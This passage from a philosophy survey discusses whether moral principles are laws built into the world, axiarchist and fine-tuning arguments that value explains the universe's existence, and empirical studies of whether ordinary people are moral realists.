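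His argument is a dilemma about how to state the principle. Suppose the principle is "If an act breaks a promise, that fully makes it wrong." Then Anna's broken promise is already enough to make her act wrong, and the principle is redundant.

Suppose instead that the principle is only that, necessarily, if an act breaks a promise, it is wrong. The principle is no longer redundant, but it does not explain anything either. One fact can guarantee another without explaining it. For example, anything red and round is necessarily red, but nobody would explain why a ball is red by saying that it is red and round and that everything red and round is red.

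A defender of laws could respond by including the principle in its own content: "If an act breaks a promise, then the broken promise *and this very principle* together make it wrong." Berker replies that this is circular. He accepts some self-reference, since "This sentence has more than two words" is both self-referring and true. But suppose there is a fact, F, which is the fact that F grounds some other fact, G. If we replace "F" with its description, we get the fact that (the fact that F grounds G) grounds G. We can repeat the replacement forever without reaching anything that could ground G on its own. Berker compares F to the sentence "This sentence is true", which would be true if it were true and false if it were false, and nothing settles which it is.

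Kit Fine's work suggests another way to avoid the problem. Fine thinks there are two kinds of grounding, normative and metaphysical. The broken promise could then be the only normative ground of the wrongness of Anna's act, while the metaphysical grounds include both the broken promise and the principle. Berker replies that if the two kinds of grounding are unrelated, it is a mystery why a principle about one should help to produce an instance of the other. And if normative grounding is just metaphysical grounding with the principle left unmentioned, then a full statement of the principle must mention the principle itself, which is again circular.

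Berker also denies that the principle explains *why* the broken promise makes Anna's act wrong. If it did, a general truth would explain one of its own instances, and he thinks that if either explains the other, the instances explain the general truth.

### Principles as laws

Fogal and Risberg think that Berker overlooks the difference between a ground and a law in posing his dilemma. When someone strikes a match and starts a fire, the laws of chemistry help to explain the fire, but they are not a second cause. Similarly, the broken promise may be the only ground of the wrongness of Anna's act, and a moral law may connect the two.

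The claim that the broken promise "fully makes it wrong" is therefore ambiguous, and the principle is not redundant on either reading. The claim may be true if it means that the broken promise is the only ground, but the explanation still needs a connection between that ground and the wrongness. Defenders of laws will deny the claim if it means that the broken promise also supplies the connection.

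They also need a way to state the law that doesn't mention the law itself. Fogal and Risberg borrow a symbol from Martin Glazier, with which one can write the law about promises as follows:

x breaks a promise <<ₓ x is wrong

The symbol "<<" means roughly "makes it the case that", and the small x shows that the law applies to acts in general. The law does not depend on its instances, and it could hold even if nobody ever broke a promise. By contrast, the statement that every act of promise-breaking is wrong may be true because of the particular acts it covers.

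Berker had already objected that English has almost no way to express Glazier's symbol. He compares natural language to water, which tends to find the important cracks in nature over time, so he is wary of a supposedly fundamental feature of reality that no ordinary expression captures. Fogal and Risberg prefer Rudolf Carnap's comparison of natural language to a pocket knife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. They treat the notion of a law as basic and do not try to define it.

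This may not satisfy Berker, who argues that taking moral laws as basic just makes the circularity basic as well. The example of the match makes his charge less convincing, since the laws of chemistry seem able to help explain a fire without mentioning themselves. But the comparison will persuade only people who already believe that the laws of nature do more than summarise events. Berker takes no official position on other kinds of law, though he says he would be willing to extend his view to them.

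Fogal and Risberg have a better argument, from supervenience, against the view that moral laws are summaries. If certain natural properties make Matti a good person, then Folke, who has exactly the same natural properties, must be good too. But if Berker is right, the explanation of Matti's goodness is entirely about Matti and implies nothing about Folke. It would be a kind of miracle if such separate explanations matched for every possible person.

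Berker could appeal to Rosen's proposed general rule that if having one property makes a thing have another, it does so for everything that has the first property. Fogal and Risberg reply that for Berker this rule would only be another summary, which would describe the match between Matti and Folke without explaining it.

If there are moral laws, whether people are good depends on their natural properties and on those laws. Matti and Folke have the same natural properties, and the same laws apply to both, so nothing could make one good and the other not.

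This does not entirely solve McPherson's puzzle. The explanation works across all possible worlds only if the laws are the same in all of them, and non-naturalists still have to accept, without further explanation, that these laws are necessary. Fogal and Risberg concede this. But it seems better to leave a few general laws unexplained than the match between every possible pair of duplicates, and McPherson's argument gives no reason to treat the two as equally bad.

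Some philosophers think that moral principles explain things but wouldn't call them laws. *Moral Principles are Not Moral Laws* uses "law" to mean a kind of generalisation, and argues that moral principles aren't laws because they explain things that these generalisations cannot. The disagreement with Fogal and Risberg may be partly verbal, since they don't think that laws are ordinary generalisations either.

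Knut Skarsaune has defended an alternative called moral platonism. A pen can be famous because Einstein owned it or because it belongs to a famous kind of pen. In the same way, "wrong" may apply to a particular lie or to lying as a kind of act. Platonists hold that a particular lie is wrong because it belongs to a wrong kind. The principle that lying is wrong is then a fact about what property lying has. If this is correct, the built-in element is a property after all, though it belongs to kinds of acts and not to particular acts.

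### Principles that follow from essences

Some realists want to explain the principles themselves. In *The Source of Normativity*, Bengson, Cuneo and Shafer-Landau (2023) ask which non-normative facts ground the most basic normative ones. They compare this with chemistry, where the facts of physics explain the most basic facts as well as the less basic ones. They think that if the damage done to children explains why it is bad to separate them from their parents, we should expect non-normative facts to explain the basic moral principles too. In 2003, Shafer-Landau thought that nothing explains these principles.

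Their proposed explanation relies on essences, as does their account of torture. In Anna's case, wrongness would be part of what it is to break a promise, or it would be by its nature a property that broken promises have. The principle would then be neither a summary nor an additional law, and it would hold in every possible world, since nothing could be a broken promise without being what a broken promise is.

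Berker also objects that a fact about essence can guarantee something without explaining why it is true. It is part of the nature of "and" that if "p and q" is true, then p is true, but p is not true *because* "p and q" is true. An essentialist could respond that it is part of the nature of promise-breaking to *make* acts wrong. Berker replies that essences explain particular cases only by first making a general claim true, and that general claims do not explain their instances.

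This assumption about how essences explain things is only his working hypothesis, and it is open to doubt. If someone asks why there is hydrogen in a particular glass of water, saying what water is seems a good answer. The main difficulty is whether wrongness is part of what promise-breaking is, in the way that hydrogen is part of what water is. People can apparently describe what it is to break a promise, or to torture someone, without mentioning wrongness.

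### Whether moral laws could have been different

Many moral principles could have been false because they depend on natural facts. Väyrynen's *Against Moral Contingentism* takes an example from Rosen, that kicking a dog for fun is wrong but would not be if dogs were armoured like armadillos and didn't mind being kicked. A pure moral law does not depend on such facts. Candidates include the utilitarian principle that people ought to maximise happiness and Kant's categorical imperative.

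Most philosophers think that pure moral laws are metaphysically necessary, so if utilitarianism is true, it could not have been false. They usually think that the laws of physics could have been different, so even if quantum theory is true, the world could have obeyed Newton's laws instead.

Rosen has argued that moral laws may be like physical laws in this respect. His argument in *What is normative necessity?* (2020) combines non-naturalism with Fine's theory that metaphysical necessities come from the essences of things. The reasoning is roughly this:

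1. A truth is metaphysically necessary only if the essences of things make it true.
2. If non-naturalism is correct, what it is to be wrong does not settle which natural kinds of act are wrong, and what it is to be an act of one of those kinds does not settle it either.
3. So the essences of things do not make it true that acts of a given natural kind are wrong.
4. So the moral laws are not metaphysically necessary.

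Bengson and colleagues can accept Fine's theory but reject the second step, because they think that some acts are wrong by their nature. Anyone who doubts this, as Moore probably would have, should find Rosen's argument harder to resist.

Rosen thinks moral laws are normatively necessary, meaning that they hold and would still have held whatever the non-moral facts had been. If breaking promises is wrong as a matter of moral law, it would still be wrong if gravity were weaker or if everybody admired people who broke their word. Since people's attitudes are among the non-moral facts, normative necessity gives robust realists all the stance-independence they need.

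But some possible worlds would be exactly like this one in every natural respect and have different moral laws. Utilitarian and Kantian worlds would both be possible, so strong supervenience would be false. Rosen can keep a weaker version by reading the box in the formula as normative necessity. Among worlds that share our moral laws, natural duplicates would still be moral duplicates, which is perhaps all the bank manager example supports. Non-naturalists would also no longer have to explain why wrongness accompanies certain natural properties in every possible world, because there would be worlds where it didn't accompany them.

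The proposal also suggests what a moral law is. Rosen (2017), in *What is a Moral Law?*, explores several accounts on which it is a true generalisation of the form "it is normatively necessary that whatever does such-and-such is wrong". Fogal and Risberg doubt that this is enough, because they do not think a generalisation, even a necessary one, can explain its instances. Rosen could be right that moral laws are normatively necessary and still need something like Glazier's symbol to say how they explain their instances.

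In *Scanlon's modal metaphysics*, Rosen (2017) recommended the same view to Scanlon, who had suggested that pure principles about reasons are metaphysically necessary. In *The Modal Status of Moral Principles* (2021), Rosen still made only a preliminary case for the view and said he aimed to show that it is "not insane". Cannon's *Moral Contingentism* (2025) surveys three versions of the claim that the fundamental moral facts could have been different, including the version about laws.

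### Wayne's World

Väyrynen thinks that contingent moral laws would lack authority. Suppose that a deontological law holds in our world, so that it is wrong to throw one person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others. In another world, which is the same in every non-moral respect, the true law is utilitarian. Väyrynen's counterpart there, Wayne, has the same character, history and surroundings as Väyrynen, but Wayne must throw the person and Väyrynen must not.

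Both laws are true where they hold, but Väyrynen points out that a true requirement need not have authority over how a person lives. It may be true that a club's rules forbid members to wear sneakers, but a member may still reasonably ask why they should care. Morality is supposed to have more authority than a club's rules. If deontology has authority over Väyrynen and utilitarianism has authority over Wayne, something should explain the difference.

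Väyrynen considers several explanations for why the two men's obligations would differ and rejects them all. The men do not differ in any natural respect. Philosophers' arguments for deontology and utilitarianism concern such things as the separateness of persons and the difference between killing and letting die, and they seem equally strong in both worlds. The only remaining difference is that the men live in different worlds, which seems no more important than one man killing on a Tuesday and another on a Thursday. Their obligations would depend on which world they happened to live in, which Väyrynen calls a "modal lottery".

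Anandi Hattiangadi had compared this with physics, where few people worry that contingent laws of nature have no deeper explanation. Väyrynen accepts that moral laws may have no deeper explanation either. But he objects that moral laws need a justification, whereas laws of nature do not, because nobody has to choose which law of gravity to follow.

In *Moral Necessitism and Scientific Contingentism*, Bhogal doubts that making the moral laws necessary would address the worry that they are arbitrary. If someone worried that God's commands were arbitrary, it would not reassure them to learn that God necessarily exists and necessarily gives those commands. This seems right as far as it goes. A person who wonders why they should follow deontology when they can imagine a world in which utilitarianism is true will hardly be reassured to learn that such a world is metaphysically impossible.

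Väyrynen can still say that only contingentists have to explain a difference between two real possibilities. Those who think the laws are necessary can deny that anyone could be in Wayne's position. His objection therefore gives contingentists another question to answer, but it does not show that their opponents have explained why moral laws have authority.

### Why physical laws seem different

Bhogal finds it strange that philosophers treat moral laws and laws of physics so differently, because they have a lot in common. Suppose Margot wrongly punches Kosta. The punch might have been acceptable in a wrestling match, but the same moral principles would have applied. Likewise, a ball that broke a window might have bounced off if thrown more gently, but the same laws of physics would have applied. In both cases, the particular facts could easily have been different, but the principles seem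 more stable.

Some philosophers think that the laws of physics are necessary. They believe that bodies with mass attract each other by the very nature of mass, so if bodies in some other world behaved differently, they would have a different property instead of mass. One motive for this view is that the masses of two planets seem enough to explain why they attract each other, without a separate law. David Armstrong proposed that a law is a special relation of "necessitation" between properties. David Lewis replied that a relation cannot guarantee anything just by having that name.

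Bhogal thinks this kind of thought is more convincing in ethics. Imagine someone comforting a partner who is in pain. If moral laws are relations like Armstrong's, that person should accept that they should not have comforted their partner had a certain relation between properties been different. To many people this will seem a bad way for a caring person to think. It would also be odd to say, "I see that this act will kill many people and save no one, but I can't understand why it is wrong until I know that the relation holds."

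In physics, the case against separate laws rests largely on Hume's idea that distinct things have no necessary connections, which many philosophers don't accept. In ethics, it rests on moral judgements about how a good person would think, which Bhogal considers more reliable. If we reject separate moral laws but don't think it is a coincidence that killings are usually wrong, the natural explanation is that this follows from what killing and wrongness are. Since the natures of things are necessary, moral principles would then be necessary too. The laws of physics might still be separate from the things they govern, in which case they could have been different.

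Defenders of moral laws can answer some of these objections. David Enoch thinks it is natural to explain why people ought to give to famine relief by mentioning both the suffering of the starving and the principle that people ought to relieve suffering when they can. A law also doesn't have to be anyone's motive. A partner's pain can be the whole reason to comfort them, while the law only connects the pain with the duty. This is a good reply to the worry about a caring person's motives, but it still implies that the duty would disappear if the law were different.

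Bhogal says he is unsure whether to believe that moral laws are necessary, and does not claim to have proved it. But if his explanation is right, people find it hard to imagine different moral laws because the wrongness of killing comes from killing and wrongness themselves. The laws would then not be an extra part of the universe, which counts against the idea that laws are what is built into the world. Fogal and Risberg can still hold that moral laws are both separate and necessary, but they would need another reason to think them necessary.

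Naturalists have a simpler explanation of the contrast between moral principles and physical laws. If natural facts alone make an act wrong, then the same natural facts make an act wrong in every possible world, so moral principles are necessary. This reasoning doesn't extend to physics, because nobody thinks that charge consists in mass. Bhogal suggests that this may be a strong argument for naturalism. He takes Rosen to favour a similar division, in which naturalists should say that moral laws are necessary and non-naturalists should say that they could have been different.

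## Value as the reason why the universe exists

Some philosophers think that value can bring things into existence, whereas moral laws, if there are any, only help to make acts right or wrong. They believe that the universe exists because it is good that it exists, or that it developed as it did partly because this would produce valuable things. This is the most literal way to understand the claim that value is built into the universe.

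### Plato and the source of existence

The idea goes back to Book VI of Plato's *Republic*, where Socrates compares the Form of the Good with the sun. Just as the sun makes things visible and makes them grow, the Good makes things knowable and gives them existence, though it is itself "beyond existence". If the Good were one more existing thing, someone could ask why it exists too. But the comparison doesn't explain how the Good produces anything. The sun makes plants grow by warming and lighting them, and the Good can't do anything similar because it is not a physical object.

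### Leslie's ethical requirement

John Leslie, who taught philosophy at the University of Guelph in Canada, has spent much of his career trying to state Plato's theory clearly. In an interview with Lougheed (2025), *An interview with John Leslie*, he says that he thought of the theory before he went to Oxford and was disgusted to find later that Plato had apparently got there first. His reasoning is roughly this:

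1. Some things are good in themselves, so it would be better for one of them to exist all alone than for there to be nothing.
2. This would be true even if there were nothing. The absence of all good things would be unfortunate, although nobody would be there to put it right.
3. So even then, there would be an ethical requirement that something good exist.
4. This requirement may be enough by itself to make something good exist.

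The requirement is not a moral duty. A dinosaur's pleasure in basking in the sun was good, but nobody had a duty to produce it.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the others, and Leslie offers it as speculation. He uses "axiarchism" for any theory on which value largely or entirely rules the world, including belief in a benevolent creator. His own theory is "extreme axiarchism", or "Platonic creation". If this theory is true and there is a God, God exists because it is good that he should.

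Roberts (2014), in *Axiarchism and Selectors*, explains why philosophers have looked to goodness for the reason the universe exists. It is a necessary truth that three cats and four more cats make seven cats, but this implies nothing about whether there are any cats. Roberts thinks truths about goodness are just as necessary but do concern existence, because they require that good things exist and bad things don't.

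It is still unclear how a demand could produce anything. A starving girl ought to have food, but no food appears until someone brings it. In *The Miracle of Theism* (1982), Mackie found no contradiction in Leslie's theory and called it "a formidable rival" to belief in a benevolent creator. But according to Leslie, Mackie thought people should treat the theory as impossible.

Leslie replies that looking for a mechanism is a mistake. The goodness of enjoying Mozart doesn't involve cogwheels, and neither would the creative power of an ethical requirement. He also thinks that this power, like goodness, supervenes on other features, so an ethical requirement that has it in one case must have it in every case exactly like that one. If such requirements are powerless, they are necessarily so. Leslie (2000) concludes in *Our place in the cosmos* that theists may suppose that the requirements necessarily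 have creative power.

Without other evidence, this would put the two possibilities on an equal footing, but the starving girl seems to be evidence that ethical requirements are powerless. Leslie answers that a requirement creates something only if no stronger requirement overrules it, such as the need for people to make their own decisions. He then has to say that a stronger requirement overrules the girl's need for food whenever she goes hungry, so his defence depends on whether he can explain the existence of evil.

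### Parfit's selectors

*Why anything?* (Parfit, 1998) treats Leslie's theory as one of several ways to explain reality as a whole. In its simplest form, the theory makes three claims: it would be best if reality were a certain way, reality is that way, and it is that way because that would be best. Parfit thinks claims about what would be best can be true "in a strong sense". He also thinks the third claim makes sense, although its "because" isn't causal.

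He finds one advantage in the theory over belief in a creator. God would be one of the things that exist, so God could not explain why anything exists at all. A law that the best possibility is the real one might explain this, because the law would not be part of the universe. And if God could exist because his existence is good, the universe could also exist because its existence is good, without needing God.

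Parfit then observes that features other than goodness could play this role. If every possible world existed, that might be because this is the fullest way for reality to be. If nothing had ever existed, that might have been because nothingness is the simplest possibility. Parfit calls such a feature a Selector. Few features are believable Selectors. For example, 58 is the smallest sum of seven different primes, but if exactly 58 worlds existed, it would be more reasonable to think that the number was an accident.

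Leslie suggests that value not only determines what reality is like but necessarily does so. Parfit disagrees. He cannot conceive of undeserved suffering not being bad, but he can easily conceive of value not determining reality, because it seems so clear that it doesn't. He uses the term "Selector" for a feature that explains why reality is as it is. The fact that it would be best for goodness to be the Selector can't explain why it is, he argues, because that fact could explain something only if goodness were already the Selector. Parfit concludes that if there is a highestSelector, it merely happens to be the highest. He thinks it could still explain a great deal, just as scientific laws do even when nothing explains them.

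Roberts objects that Parfit's other Selectors explain nothing. The fact that a world would be the fullest possible is no reason for it to exist, whereas a good world ought to exist. Roberts compares asking why value rules with asking why anyone should be moral. He thinks neither question requires a further principle, because ethical requirements have their own authority.

But a requirement can have authority without having the power to bring about what it requires. Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop whom Roberts quotes on the authority of conscience, thought conscience would govern the world if it had as much power as authority. People who cause needless suffering ignore a requirement that has full authority over them. Roberts may have explained why a good world ought to exist, but has not explained why it does exist.

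### Nagel's directed tendencies

Thomas Nagel, in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), asks the narrower question of why the universe came to contain life, value and creatures who can recognise value. He illustrates the sort of answer he wants with an example that Lott repeats in *Explaining Value* (2014). Someone types "3 + 5 =" into a calculator and the figure 8 appears. The movements of electrons explain why that figure appears, but to explain why it is the *right* answer, one also has to mention the rule of arithmetic that the calculator's designer built into it. Nagel thinks that physics and natural selection, like the movements of electrons, provide only the first kind of explanation and leave the emergence of value as an accident.

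Nagel suggests that some laws of nature favour certain outcomes. He doesn't appeal to a designer, because he is an atheist. For his suggestion to work, the ordinary laws of physics would have to leave open several possible next states of the universe, presumably each with its own probability. States on the way to the favoured outcomes would also have to be more probable than the ordinary laws make them.

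Suppose the ordinary laws gave some molecules one chance in a million of forming a chain that can copy itself. A directed law might raise this to one in a thousand, because such chains can lead to living things. Nobody would be guiding the molecules, but life would arise partly because value requires it.

Nagel says he is "not confident" that the idea of direction without intention makes sense, though he doesn't see why it shouldn't. His proposal is less obscure than Leslie's in one respect, because it describes how a directed law would change the probabilities of physical events. In principle, scientists could look for this effect.

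Lott doubts that moral realists need directed laws. Suppose a man gives a friend an aspirin. To understand what he is doing, we may have to mention that headaches are bad, and a realist will add that they really are bad. But this is a claim about how to understand the man's action, and it is compatible with any account of how creatures like him came to exist. Lott thinks Nagel turns to directed laws because of his idea of what a satisfying alternative to materialism would have to explain, not because of his realism.

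### Goff and fine-tuning

Philip Goff's case for cosmic purpose starts from fine-tuning. Many physicists believe that life would be impossible if certain features of the universe were even slightly different. Philosophy Now's *Does the Cosmos Have a Purpose* gives the example of the dark energy in empty space, which must be more than zero but no more than 10⁻¹²² units. Otherwise, the universe would have collapsed or blown apart before planets could form. The physicist Luke Barnes puts the odds of a universe fit for life at 1 in 10¹³⁵.

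Parfit argues that a set of numbers can need explaining even if every set is equally unlikely. He imagines a prisoner who will be shot unless his gaoler picks the longest of a thousand straws. Each straw is equally likely to be picked, but if the gaoler picks the longest one, the prisoner should suspect that someone rigged the draw.

Goff, in *Why?* (2023), argues that the universe is directed towards certain goals, such as the emergence of life. According to his Value-Selection Hypothesis, some of the numbers in physics are as they are because they allow for a universe that contains things of value. *Why?* supports this with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two competing hypotheses, the theorem implies:

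P(V | F) / P(C | F) = [P(F | V) / P(F | C)] × [P(V) / P(C)]

V is the hypothesis that value determined the numbers, C is the hypothesis that they arose by chance, and F is the fact that they allow for life. Suppose someone initially thinks that V is a billion times less likely than C, but that V would make F certain. Using Barnes's figure for the probability of F given C, V becomes 10¹²⁶ times more likely than C once F is taken into account.

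Numbers this large may be a reason to doubt the cosmology behind them. When Parfit used a milder figure, one in a billion billion, William Flesch replied in a letter to the *London Review of Books* that cosmologists were far more likely than that to have made a mistake. The formula also compares V only with chance, so any other hypothesis that would lead us to expect F gains support in the same way.

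The main rival to explaining the universe by its value is the hypothesis that there are many universes with different conditions. A few would then allow for life, and living things could find themselves only in those. Parfit compares this to a gaoler who picks a straw so many times that picking the longest once is no surprise. He considers this hypothesis more cautious than belief in God.

Goff thinks this explanation rests on a mistake about probability. Ian Hacking made a similar charge in 1987 against the theory that universes come one after another. He compared it to the reasoning of a gambler who walks in, sees someone roll a double six and concludes that the player must have been rolling for a long time. Earlier rolls would make a double six more likely at some point, but they would not make this roll more likely to be one. Roger White later extended the charge to universes that exist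 side by side, which would not make *this* universe any more likely to allow for life.

Defenders of many universes can reply that the gambler might have walked in on any roll, whereas nobody could have observed a lifeless universe. Nagel is unimpressed by appeals to this fact, because telling a passenger that he would otherwise be dead doesn't explain why the air pressure in a jet is close to that at sea level. But his example involves only one jet, so it doesn't settle whether the fact that nobody could observe a lifeless universe becomes relevant if there are many universes.

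Goff also has to explain how value could affect the numbers in physics. He considers several possibilities, including that we live in a computer simulation, and favours the view that the universe is itself a conscious mind. This makes his proposal easier to understand than Leslie's, since a mind can aim at something because it is good. But it leaves the mind's existence unexplained, so value would help to explain what the universe is like but not why it exists.

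### The existence of evil

Parfit rejects Leslie's theory because of evil. If there is pointless suffering, our world cannot be part of the best possible universe. Puccetti (1993) also objects, in *Does the Universe exist because it ought to?*, that this universe could certainly be better. Nagasawa (2021) argues in *Personal Theism vs. A-personal Axiarchism* that replacing God with an impersonal requirement does not remove the difficulty.

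In *Infinity and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Leslie first makes the problem harder by asking why, if goodness explains what exists, there are earthquakes and plagues, or even minds as limited as ours, when there could have been infinitely many minds that each know infinitely many things worth knowing. He answers that there may well be infinitely many such minds, and nothing else. Our universe and countless others would be patterns in the thought of one of them. Ours might be far from the best of these universes, but that would be no reason to wish it destroyed.

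This could explain why a flawed universe exists, as long as it is better than nothing. But it makes the theory very hard to test. Parfit points out that our world's mixture of good and bad is what we should expect if every possible world existed, or if there were no Selector. A very good world would have been evidence for Leslie's theory, since the existence of many universes could not explain why ours was so much better than life requires.

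Goff agrees that evil counts heavily against an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly good God. Mind Matters (2023) quotes him as calling the argument from evil "one of the most compelling philosophical arguments there is". A conscious universe need not have all those perfections, so suffering doesn't rule it out. But the less power or goodness it has, the less reason there is to expect it to set the numbers in physics for the sake of value.

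Nagel replies by giving up the idea that the universe tends towards the good. Life brought both good and evil into the world, so he proposes instead a tendency towards many complex forms of life, for which things can go well or badly. No amount of suffering could refute this proposal. But a law that favoured complex living things would have the same effects whether or not anything was really good or bad for them, so it isn't clear what value adds to the explanation.

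### Realism without cosmic purpose

Leslie's theory depends on value being objective, since a fictional requirement could not create anything, and he admits that intrinsic value might be "as fictitious as dragons". But moral realists need not accept the theory. Parfit rejected it even though he believed in objective value. Cruelty could be just as wrong in a universe that came about by chance. Even the "unseen order" that Bengson and colleagues believe in does not guarantee that justice will win or explain why the universe exists.

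Most realists probably agree with Parfit about this. Roberts, who defends Plato's idea, says that philosophers now typically dismiss it. Realism may even make Plato's idea harder to accept, because if suffering really is bad, the world contains a great deal that a universe governed by value should not.

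## Whether ordinary people think value is built into the world

Few people outside philosophy have asked whether value could have created the universe, but many philosophers think that ordinary people are moral realists. Pölzler (2016), in *Revisiting Folk Moral Realism*, quotes Jonathan Dancy's remark that "we take moral value to be part of the fabric of the world". Dancy argued that because people experience value this way, they should assume that acts have the moral properties they seem to have, unless there is evidence to the contrary.

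This argument from moral experience gives realists only a presumption in their favour. Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Empirical research on folk moral objectivism*, distinguish several reasons for granting this presumption. Realism may be the best explanation of why morality seems objective. People may also be entitled to believe whatever seems true to them until they find a reason not to. Some realists add that their view would vindicate how people already think, but Pölzler and Wright object that metaethics should aim at truth rather than at preserving convenient beliefs.

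Mackie agreed that ordinary people think of values as objective. His case against morality depends on this, because the absence of objective values would not make moral claims untrue if those claims were never meant to describe such values. Philosophers on both sides had little evidence of what ordinary people think beyond introspection and conversations with students until psychologists began to test the claim in the early 2000s.

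### Facts, morals, conventions and tastes

*The psychology of meta-ethics* (Goodwin and Darley, 2008) reports the most influential of these experiments. Fifty Princeton undergraduates rated how strongly they agreed with 26 statements and classed each as true, false or "an opinion or attitude". Some were factual, such as that Boston is further north than Los Angeles. Others were moral claims (robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is bad), social conventions (it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a seminar) or matters of taste (Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton).

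For each student, the experimenters then chose five statements the student had a strong opinion about, and told the student that someone else disagreed. Students scored 3 for objectivity if they had called a statement true or false and now said that the other person was surely mistaken. They scored 1 if they had called it an opinion and now said that perhaps neither person was mistaken. Mixed answers scored 2. The averages were 2.91 for facts, 2.56 for moral claims, 2.00 for conventions and 1.34 for tastes.

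In a second experiment, with 71 Princeton undergraduates and five students from a theological seminary, Goodwin and Darley asked whether there could be a correct answer, instead of having participants choose between truth and opinion. Moral claims scored 2.60, not significantly less than the 2.70 for facts. Beebe and Sackris (2016), in *Moral objectivism across the lifespan*, also found that people treat moral claims as almost as objective as physical facts, though younger people did so less.

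On these averages, people look like realists, but their answers varied widely by topic. In the first experiment, 61% of the students called the claim about bank robbery true. Only 2% said the same of the claim that abortion is permissible, and 8% of the matching claim about assisted death, although on average they agreed with both. Only 13 of the 50 students put all eight moral claims in the same category. The averages also cover only claims that a student felt strongly about, which probably made morality look more objective than a random selection would have.

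### Certainty, agreement and culture

A student might have chosen "true" to express certainty and "opinion" to express doubt. Goodwin and Darley reply that the students agreed strongly with many statements of taste and still called them opinions. That is a fair reply, but certainty may have had some influence, since people who agreed more strongly with a moral claim also tended to treat it as more objective. When Goodwin and Darley adjusted scores for strength of agreement, the difference between moral claims and conventions was no longer statistically significant in the first experiment, but it remained in the second.

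Goodwin and Darley later found that people treat a moral claim as more objective when they believe that most others accept it. Participants may have confused agreement with objectivity, the mistake Mackie warned against, or they may have treated agreement as evidence of objectivity, which would be more reasonable.

Pölzler's reanalysis of the early studies raises a more basic problem. A relativist can say it is true that robbing banks is wrong, because her culture condemns it, so the answer "true" does not identify realists. In Goodwin and Darley's first experiment, 86% of the students called a statement about driving on the left true, more than for any moral claim, although which side to drive on is a standard example of a convention.

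Pölzler thinks the choice between truth and opinion really separates people who think moral claims can be true from non-cognitivists. "Opinion" made up 62% of the answers about moral claims in the first experiment, and "no correct answer" 47% in the second. If Pölzler is right, about half the answers were anti-realist, and some of the others may have been too.

The questions about disagreement have a similar flaw. Someone who thinks a culture's majority view determines what is wrong there will, like a realist, say that one of two disagreeing Princeton students is mistaken. Pölzler (2018), in *How to Measure Moral Realism*, adds that researchers have sometimes confused whether moral truths are objective with whether they apply to everyone.

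Pölzler concludes that the early studies support pluralism, the view that people are realists about some moral issues but not others. Later experiments using Goodwin and Darley's questions also support pluralism. When participants decided for themselves which statements were moral, the proportion who treated a moral statement as objective ranged from 5% to 85%, depending on the statement.

### Explaining the positions first

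In *Anti-Realist Pluralism* (2019), Pölzler and Wright tried to avoid these problems by teaching participants the relevant distinctions. They recruited 98 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and 74 students at the College of Charleston. They explained the difference between a moral claim, such as that eating meat is wrong, and a claim about the nature of morality, and then tested whether participants had understood it. They excluded 55 people for reasons such as failing attention checks, rushing, or copying their explanations from Wikipedia, which left 117.

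In one task, participants read plain descriptions of six theories and chose one. In another, they said whether moral facts are more like discoveries, divine commandments, cultural inventions, individual inventions or illusions. They also considered moral disagreements within one culture. Those who said that only one side was right then considered a disagreement between cultures, so that the researchers could tell realists from cultural relativists.

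Anti-realist answers made up 77% of the answers about morality in general and 89% of the answers about particular moral claims. Half the participants gave consistently anti-realist answers, and none gave consistently realist ones. The most popular views were that moral truth depends on a person's culture (36% of the general answers) and that it depends on the individual (25%). The realist share of the general answers falls from 23% to 13% if we exclude people who think that right and wrong depend on God's will.

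Pölzler and Wright also scored their data the older way, counting as a realist everyone who said that only one side of a disagreement within a culture was right. This raised the share of realists from 13% to 35% for morality in general and from 11% to 40% for particular claims. The increase is good evidence that earlier researchers had counted many relativists as realists.

However, the new design may have favoured anti-realism, because most tasks offered four anti-realist answers and only two realist ones. When participants chose among the six theories, 68% picked an anti-realist one, close to the 67% expected from random choice. The figure is therefore weaker evidence that people are anti-realists than it first appears, although participants were not choosing at random, since 30% picked non-cognitivism and only 4% picked error theory.

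The answers about particular claims are also odd. Pölzler and Wright's participants gave realist answers more often about abortion (14%) than about refusing to hire someone because of their race (2%). In Goodwin and Darley's second experiment, 22% thought there could be a correct answer about abortion, and 79% thought so about racial discrimination. Pölzler and Wright used a statement that such discrimination was *not* wrong, and the negative may have confused people.

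### Progress, knowledge and error

David Brink, one of the Cornell realists, thought people also reveal their realism by believing in moral progress, moral knowledge and moral mistakes. In *Moral progress, knowledge and error* (2022), Pölzler, Zijlstra and Dijkstra tested this on 409 people, 398 of them American. Participants could say, for example, that progress can bring people closer to the objective truth, that there can be progress only from the perspective of a culture or individual, or that there can be none. Some participants answered about whole subjects, such as morality and science, and the rest about particular statements.

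The table gives the percentage of answers in which people chose the objective option. In each cell, the first figure is for a subject in general and the second is for particular statements.

| Subject | Progress | Knowledge | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 47 / 34 | 48 / 33 | 45 / 28 |
| Social conventions | 48 / 30 | 54 / 33 | 51 / 28 |
| Personal preferences | 50 / 25 | 50 / 23 | 43 / 23 |
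| Science | 84 / 54 | 83 / 68 | 78 / 46 |

People treated morality much more like convention and taste than like science. But about half the participants said that there could be objective progress on personal preferences, and fewer than half the answers about particular scientific statements allowed for objective error, even though one of the statements was that the earth is flat. Many participants probably did not understand the options as the researchers did, so it is hard to take all the figures at face value.

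To address this worry, Pölzler and colleagues repeated the study with 99 philosophers and philosophy students, whom they asked to put aside their theories and report the commitments that guide them in ordinary life. These participants did not predominantly believe in objective moral progress, knowledge and error either.

### What participants thought the questions meant

Bush and Moss (2020) argue in *Misunderstanding Metaethics* that most people don't interpret such questions as philosophers intend. Goodwin and Darley had asked participants why they thought the other person disagreed with them, and excluded only seven of 102 responses because of misunderstandings. Bush and Moss reread 100 of these responses and judged that only about 41% clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes, while 44% attributed it to something else. One participant supposed that anyone who denied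 that robbing a bank was bad must be thinking of extreme circumstances. A realist could also say this and conclude that neither person was mistaken.

Bush and Moss also cite an experiment in which James Beebe asked participants about two people who disagreed over whether Julius Caesar drank wine on his twenty-first birthday. Among American participants, 45% said both could be correct, and later researchers found similar proportions in China, Poland and Ecuador. Hardly anyone believes that Caesar both drank wine and didn't, so these participants probably meant that either person might be right, since nobody can find out. People who say that both sides could be correct about abortion may mean the same.

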